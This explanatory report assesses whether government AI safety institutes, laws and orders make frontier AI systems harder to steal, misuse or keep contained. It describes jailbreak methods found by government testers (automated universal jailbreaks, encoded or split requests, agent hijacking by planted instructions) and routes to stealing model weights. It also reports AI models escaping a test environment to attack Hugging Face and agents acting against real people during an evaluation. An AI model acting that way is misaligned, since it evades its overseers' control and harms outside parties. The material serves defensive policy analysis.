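# Do national AI safety initiatives make frontier AI systems more secure?

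## What are national AI safety initiatives, and what does security mean here?

National AI safety initiatives are the institutes, laws, orders and programmes through which governments try to reduce serious risks from advanced AI. Almost all date from 2023 or later. Britain and the United States run institutes that test new models, the European Union has put legal duties on developers, and some American states have passed their own laws, which this report counts as national initiatives. A few companies build advanced AI systems and people use them everywhere, so it is not obvious that one government's actions at home make these systems more secure for the world.

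### Frontier systems and their weights

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and tools through which it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. An AI agent is a system whose added software lets a model plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

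The model itself is a network of simple processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between them to improve the model's outputs, and the numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them and, with enough hardware, run the model without repeating the training.

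The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own or a partner's service, where it can watch for abuse and cut off customers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, notes that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it. Users can also get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or jailbreaking (finding inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse).

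### Three meanings of security

People use "AI security" for at least three different things, and an initiative can help with one and do nothing for the others.

Theft protection means keeping a model, its training secrets and the machines that hold it from being stolen or tampered with. The model's weights are the obvious target but not the only one. In October 2026, security researchers at Xint described a flaw in compaction, a process in OpenAI's service. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let them move a model's reasoning traces (the working it produces on the way to an answer) from one model to another. A rival could use such traces to train a cheaper imitation without stealing the weights.

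Misuse resistance is how hard it is to make a deployed model help with serious harm, or to turn it against its own user. The attacker is typically a customer with an ordinary account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Containment means keeping an AI agent within the systems and actions its operators have allowed. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). The attack did not result from theft of the models or prompting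 by an outside customer.

Public debate mixes these meanings. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, from early 2025, the experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches, and some of them classify jailbreaks as a "safety" issue. When the British government renamed its institute that same month, it used "security" to refer to the harm criminals and hostile states could do with AI, which is mostly misuse. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) describe a similar confusion over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. They argue that policymakers saw a misuse problem when they should have seen a loss-of-control problem.

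Misuse resistance depends on theft protection, because a thief who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A customer who jailbreaks a closed model gets a harmful answer but no copy of the model, so theft protection can hold even when misuse resistance fails.

### Four kinds of initiative

Testing institutes are state bodies that examine models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, write that they evaluate systems, do research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics, but generally lack regulatory power. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). UK AISI has no legislative basis,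 as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, so its work with developers depends on their consent. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

Duties on developers are legal requirements with penalties attached. The fullest example is the EU's AI Act, described in *National Governance*, an online textbook chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models to the list. Developers of these models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

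Access and export controls determine who may obtain a model, or the chips and computing services needed to make one. Examples include export limits on advanced chips and Executive Order 14409, the 2026 US order on reviewing models with strong cyber capabilities before release.

Public funding pays for research that companies may do too little of. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. By February 2026, AISI and its partners had assembled £27 million and selected 60 projects, according to *Updates on AISI's work*.

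Each kind has a plausible route to each sort of security, though some routes are much shorter than others.

| | Theft protection | Misuse resistance | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Probe a developer's defences and advise on repairs | Find jailbreaks before release, report them, test again | Check whether agents can break out of test environments and whether monitors notice |
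| Duties on developers | Set a minimum level of protection for weights and data centres | Make adversarial testing compulsory | Make developers assess loss-of-control risks and report incidents |
| Controls on access or export | Reduce the number of people and places with access; check who is renting computing power | Give risky capabilities to vetted defenders first | Delay the wide release of an agent that has escaped in tests |
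| Publicly funded research | Develop better secure hardware and leak detection | Develop training methods that make refusals harder to undo | Develop better monitoring and more reliable agents |

The weakest entry is probably the one for access controls and containment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a developer's testing programme, where a rule about release does not apply. Testing institutes, by contrast, can examine a model at any stage, but only if the developer lets them, and they can recommend a repair but not order it.

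### From Bletchley to the turn towards cyber risk

The institutes began with a British taskforce set up in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, secured promises from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give the taskforce access to their models before release, according to Kore and Dhawan. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how they trained them, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's defences). Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and capacity. On 1 November governments and companies met at Bletchley Park, north of London, for the first AI Safety Summit. That month Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent institute and the United States announced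 its own. Japan followed early in 2024, and the institutes formed an international network later that year.

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. In the EU, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. From then on, the United States relied mainly on cooperation with companies, while the EU relied on law.

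In 2026 hacking brought governments' attention back to a common subject. In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could find and exploit serious software flaws. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

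### What the cyber ranges measured

Much of the evidence behind these warnings comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over on its own. In April 2026 the strongest result came from The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

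The institute cautioned that the network was small and weakly protected, that nobody was defending it during the attack, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, built around industrial control systems. The April result therefore showed that a model could take over a poorly protected network once it had access, but not how it would perform against a well-protected one.

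A newer version of Mythos soon cleared every cyber range UK AISI then had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and the latest models exceeded even that faster trend.

It then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. This network followed many of the practices that defenders recommend, and its builders did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all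 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

A member of the public with an ordinary account could not simply repeat the exercise against a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

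A range measures what a model can do to other people's networks, not how secure the model is. But it does indicate how much harm a security failure could do, and that potential harm rose steeply between April and December. The December test isn't representative of public use because safeguards were disabled, but someone who stole the weights could disable them too. Without misuse resistance, a paying customer could now use the model to take over a hardened network for less than $200. An agent that can find an unplanned route into such a network is also harder to keep inside a test environment.

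The damage seen so far is more ordinary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and says the attacks exploit no new weaknesses.

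### How an effect would be shown

People disagree sharply about whether governments have helped, and a list of what governments have done won't settle the question. In early 2025, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that everything done up to then was "largely ineffective". That December, the UK government said that its institute was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before wide release.

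Such lists record activity. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is a lot of work, but the count doesn't show whether any developer changed anything as a result.

An outcome is a change in how hard attacks are. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the success rate of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, had been falling, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. OpenAI's refusal figures also measure an outcome, and they show why the number of attempts matters. If each request in its jailbreak test were an independent try (a rough guide only, since real attackers learn as they go), a refusal rate of 59% would give ten tries a 1 − 0.59^10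 chance of at least one success, or over 99%. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the chance would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%, which is a large improvement but still means that an attacker making ten tries would succeed more often than not.

Outcome measures are also inherently limited. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent. The same is true of weaknesses. If testers find no jailbreak in a month, one may still exist that would take them longer to find.

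It is also hard to know what companies would have done without government involvement. OpenAI credits Astra's higher refusal rate to new training techniques, and it has commercial and legal reasons to want a higher rate whatever governments do. But UK AISI has also worked with OpenAI on model security since at least 2025, so the government could have contributed nothing to the gain or a substantial part of it, and we can't tell which from the refusal rate alone. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It scores companies against promises they made to the Biden administration, and OpenAI earns a point because the document it published with its o1 model included safety evaluations, but OpenAI might have published them without the promise.

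Kore and Dhawan suggest several measures for judging institutes, including public trust, scientific output, influence on policy and influence on industry practice. Only the last comes close to measuring whether institutes make frontier AI systems more secure. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which government testers find a flaw the company had missed, the company repairs it, and a second round of testing shows that the attack now fails or takes much longer. For laws, one could compare developers that are covered with those that are not, or the same developer before and after the law applied. The end of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 offers a similar comparison. If companies protected their model weights just as well afterwards, the order's reporting requirement was not what kept those protections in place, although it may have helped to introduce them.

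## Does government testing make frontier models harder to misuse?

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that government testers from CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products, and of the repairs that followed. These accounts are the best public evidence that a national initiative has made frontier AI systems harder to misuse, because they connect specific findings to specific changes. But both companies have reasons to look careful and to stay on good terms with governments, so the accounts are weaker evidence of how much credit the governments deserve.

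### Access, attack and repair

A commercial AI system usually has several layers of defence against misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read conversations and block harmful material. The developer may also ban accounts that are flagged too often. A customer who gets no answer can't easily tell which layer was responsible.

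Government testers work with much more information. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. UK AISI could switch off some defences to test the others separately and could read the monitors' reasoning traces. OpenAI also disabled the system that would have banned the testers.

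In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave both institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also let them see its classifiers' scores as they worked. A score is more useful to an attacker than a plain refusal, because it shows whether a small change has brought a failed attack closer to success.

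Developers still give this access voluntarily, but more have agreed to since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and every major American frontier developer was taking part. UK AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026.

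The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's red team attacking an unnamed system that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the system eventually gave detailed instructions.

The main target is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) distinguishes this from getting a model to say something toxic once. Davies, who leads the red team, is concerned with harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model and so require a method that keeps working.

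The testers report what they find, the company changes its safeguards, and the testers attack the new version. UK AISI and OpenAI worked this way from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's results. Anthropic and its government testers were in contact daily during critical phases.

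Testers find more vulnerabilities through repeated work than in a single test before launch, partly because they get to know the system. Anthropic writes that sustained collaboration uncovers more complex vulnerabilities. In one of its examples, government testers built an automated system that improves attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In a single short test, they might have recorded only the weak version.

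Repairs also need testing, because a change may block the exact attack reported but not a close variant. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* acknowledges that UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

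### What the testers found in 2025

CAISI's best-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and got around the product's other protections by combining them with agent hijacking, an attack in which planted instructions take over an agent's behaviour. The vulnerabilities had at first looked useless to an attacker because of those protections.

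The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

This is strong evidence that government testers can add something. They found a serious flaw in a product that was already on the market, and they needed expertise in both conventional hacking and AI to do it. The case is not ideal, because OpenAI does not describe a second attack on the repaired product. The repair was also unusually fast. Anthropic notes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks, so not every finding is likely to lead to a fix the next day.

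UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was slower and broader. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Several of the flaws were in how OpenAI had connected the parts of the product, and they let harmful inputs or outputs bypass the moderation system. Testing the model alone would have missed these flaws. OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure improvements to its monitors.

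In this case there is evidence from later rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger by the end of the work. By then, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker who raised that many flags would probably lose the account before the attack was ready. So the safeguards had become more useful even though the experts could still beat them.

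Both institutes worked with Anthropic to test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that misleading annotations could get material past early versions, and that harmful requests could be disguised by encoding them or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the annotation weakness and improved its detection of disguised content.

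The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than just block that one attack. This is probably the most valuable repair in the two accounts, because it should also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet. However, Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures, so it is difficult to say how much harder the redesign made attacks.

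### How long a jailbreak takes

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards mainly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, from December 2025, they took about 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

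| System and type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system from 2024–25, biological | About 10 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Leading system released six months later, biological | Over 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
| One model in 2025, biological | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
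| Recent model from a less protected developer | About 30 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 in April 2026, cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI |

The UK government described the rise from minutes to hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the institute does not name the two systems compared, and they may come from different developers. The 10-minute attack was also already public, so part of the gap may reflect a developer's failure to fix a known vulnerability, whereas testers had to invent a new attack for the later system. That is still real progress, but it doesn't mean that frontier models in general became 40 times harder to break.

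Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and it can understate or overstate how hard a model is to misuse. The testers are experts with inside information, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. But 7 hours is about one working day, which would not deter a determined group, and whoever finds a universal jailbreak can pass it on. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that the tests record whether the model complied, and that the model's answer may still be wrong or of no use to a novice.

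Attack methods are also improving. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could reduce the expert time needed to find a jailbreak even if safeguards did not weaken, so times measured in 2025 and late 2026 may not be comparable.

The newest figures mostly concern hacking. The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took about as long as the best biological result of 2025. Davies had found that safeguards against non-biological misuse could often be broken in about 10 minutes, so protection against cyber misuse may have caught up, although the models and requests were different. Penligent, a security vendor, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. These kept working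 throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The AI Security Institute argues that making safeguards take longer to break is useful even if experts always succeed eventually. It says strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to obtain, and it calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use the time to repair software, strengthen public health defences or write rules. The delay lasts only until comparable capabilities appear in models without such safeguards, including open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards.

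### How much credit governments deserve

Safeguards could have improved for reasons unrelated to government testing, perhaps because more capable models are better at recognizing a trick. UK AISI examined this with data from a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan, in which people attacked a range of models. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a standard test of AI capability. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.097), with GPQA scores accounting for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them.

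This makes it more plausible that government testing helps, since testing is part of that effort. But it equally supports the view that the companies did most of the work themselves. Alongside UK AISI's tests in 2025, OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. For GPT-5.6 the next year, it used over 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years of work by a single AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*. Davies, who might be expected to stress the institute's role, attributes the large gains to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers and extra training.

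The searches for GPT-5.6 are also one of the better arguments for outside testers. Even after OpenAI used all that computing on its own search, UK AISI still found jailbreaks in every round, so the government's search was not redundant. OpenAI might have found the same attacks later, or another outside tester might have, but OpenAI had them in time to act before launch because UK AISI reported them.

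Outsiders other than government testers also find weaknesses, however. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still worked with the US government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

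CAISI's contribution there was mainly to check someone else's finding and the company's repair. Such checks are useful because developers and outsiders often disagree about whether a jailbreak is serious. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, for example, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The industry has no agreed scale for settling such disputes. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. An independent body with access to the system could apply such a scale more credibly than the developer.

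The documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest a smaller role for governments. On OpenAI's test of high-risk biological requests, Astra refused 97.3% of attacks, up from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits its new training methods for the improvement. Sol's score is artificially low, since the test uses prompts designed to beat earlier models, and the test leaves out the classifiers that protect the public product. Still, half of the prompts came from an attacking AI that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize attacks it had already seen.

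OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions the company's own automated searches, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and four private red-teaming firms in its account of jailbreak testing, but no government body. The private firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches did find new ones, and the company took measures against them. Its private testers can also see which layer of the safeguards blocked an attack, so governments are no longer the only ones with this kind of inside access. UK AISI had meanwhile paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

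Earlier government work may still have helped Astra. OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing and found no material decline in its defences. The company does not say who discovered those jailbreaks, but UK AISI had reported enough attacks on earlier OpenAI models that some were probably included. If so, the institute's findings from 2025 or early 2026 continued to improve OpenAI's products after the company fixed the original flaws. This benefit is almost impossible to measure from outside.

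Almost everything the public knows about the repairs comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is only a few sentences long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the concrete improvements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to those posts, but it confirms that the developers gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. UK AISI also writes that its work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, but it does not report what happened to each one.

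The companies' general praise for the partnership therefore deserves little weight. Their specific admissions deserve more, because a company gains little from inventing a flaw that would have let strangers impersonate its customers, or from falsely claiming that it had to redesign its defences. UK AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's progress falls between the two, because the institute had seen the system from the inside and repeatedly tried to break it, but was also judging the results of its own project.

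Safeguards vary widely across the industry, which is harder to reconcile with a large effect from government testing. Davies' team had worked with most of the frontier developers by December 2025, yet some recent models took about 5 hours to break and others about 30 minutes. If testing were enough, the differences should have been smaller. Much seems to depend on whether a company has the people and the will to act on a report. Safeguards also vary within a single model. They improved most against biological misuse, where UK AISI and OpenAI worked together most intensively, but the companies had already made it a priority and built special classifiers for it. Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against, since blocking these requests interferes with fewer legitimate uses.

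Government testing has made some widely used models harder to misuse, and its findings clearly led to fixes in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers. Governments probably deserve a minor share of the credit for the rise in attack time from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and the companies that built the defences deserve most of it. UK AISI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how long an attack took before and after its reports to each developer, and which flaws the developer had already found.

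## Can governments keep frontier models from being stolen or tampered with?

Government testers helped improve models' safeguards, but these work only while a model runs on machines its developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and account bans, and can train it to stop refusing requests.

The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights matter more than a company's other secrets because a thief who has them doesn't need the data, computing power and engineering that went into training. To run the model, the thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture (its basic design), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent for about 750 words.

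The loss is also permanent. A company can reset its customers' passwords if they are stolen, but it can't change a stolen copy of a model that someone else is already running. RAND counts one or two cases in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

Model weights can take up terabytes, and the time needed to copy them makes them easier to guard than most secrets. If a company limits the traffic leaving a data centre to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to extract one terabyte, and the security team has that long to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

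### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to an armed break-in. It then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
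|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and mass untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular updates, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
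| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that shield weights even while using them, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

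Defending against stronger attackers takes more layers because they tend to have more zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. A company can often withstand an attacker with two zero-days if it has separate barriers and good monitoring. A state may have 50, enough to get through several barriers and disable the monitoring.

Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Even if a company has excellent software, its model weights can still be stolen if it leaves a spare copy on a less secure server or an engineer takes a bribe.

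The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a top priority. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out initial requirements for AI data centres at that level, but building one that meets them would take much more work.

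### Where companies stand

By December 2025, 11 of the 12 companies with published frontier safety policies had included the security of model weights in them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR compared the companies' commitments and did not assess the security they had built.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing traffic, but it does so through the network, while SL4 requires limits in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

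Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently keep out sophisticated insiders or states with chains of zero-days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's document of that name. Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not those attackers. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, "roughly SL3" may be a little generous.

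Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including requiring two people to approve access and making staff with special cloud privileges re-authenticate hourly. It redacted caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known gaps.

The company also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it is adding computing power at many providers, some with immature security, and AI is improving faster than defences are. When a developer checks customers more strictly or makes its model harder to imitate, stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive, because the same capability is harder to get through ordinary access. The improvements in misuse resistance since 2025 have therefore probably increased the need for theft protection.

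### What only a state can supply

A company can buy encryption, guards and good engineers. It can't buy everything it would need against a hostile intelligence service.

AI companies' most important security gap may be their lack of intelligence about attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defences around publicly known attacks will therefore underestimate the threat, but a government that watches foreign hacking groups can warn it.

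Governments can also vet staff against records that employers never see, and their counter-intelligence services look for foreign agents. Both matter because RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Testers with security clearances can test a company's defences with classified attack methods that private testers don't have.

Criminal law matters most for secrets that technical barriers can't protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. The threat of prison might deter an employee from doing that, while limits on network traffic can't prevent it. But prosecution comes after the loss, and governments can't easily prosecute a foreign officer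 who directs the theft from their own country.

A state may have reasons not to share the security flaws it knows about. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for its own use. According to reports that RAND cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the flaw behind EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, years before the public learned of it. Chinese groups have also obtained NSA vulnerabilities years before they were publicly disclosed. So the agency best placed to warn an AI company about a flaw may be using that flaw, and others may have it too.

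### What governments have done

The most widely useful government contribution so far may be American federal security standards written for purposes other than frontier AI. RAND built its security levels partly from these standards, so a company that wants to improve can start from existing rules. SL3 includes NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, SL4 includes the strict federal standard for cloud services, and SL5 requires the equivalent of top-secret protection.

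Executive Order 14110 went further by requiring companies to report on how they protected model weights. After this requirement ended in January 2025, companies did not visibly weaken their protections. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and that the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards. So companies probably did not need the reporting requirement to maintain weight security, although they might have done more if it had remained.

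The main American measure since then is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet personnel
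- joint red-teaming and security research that companies can't do alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

This is close to a list of what only a state can supply, but it commits nobody to any particular item, and a company may decline. The memorandum also orders a roadmap for AI computing facilities with high security requirements and a set of baseline security practices, but both are for national security agencies. Its strongest language on tampering also concerns the government's own systems. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that neither an adversary nor a supplier can, without federal approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that the military depends on.

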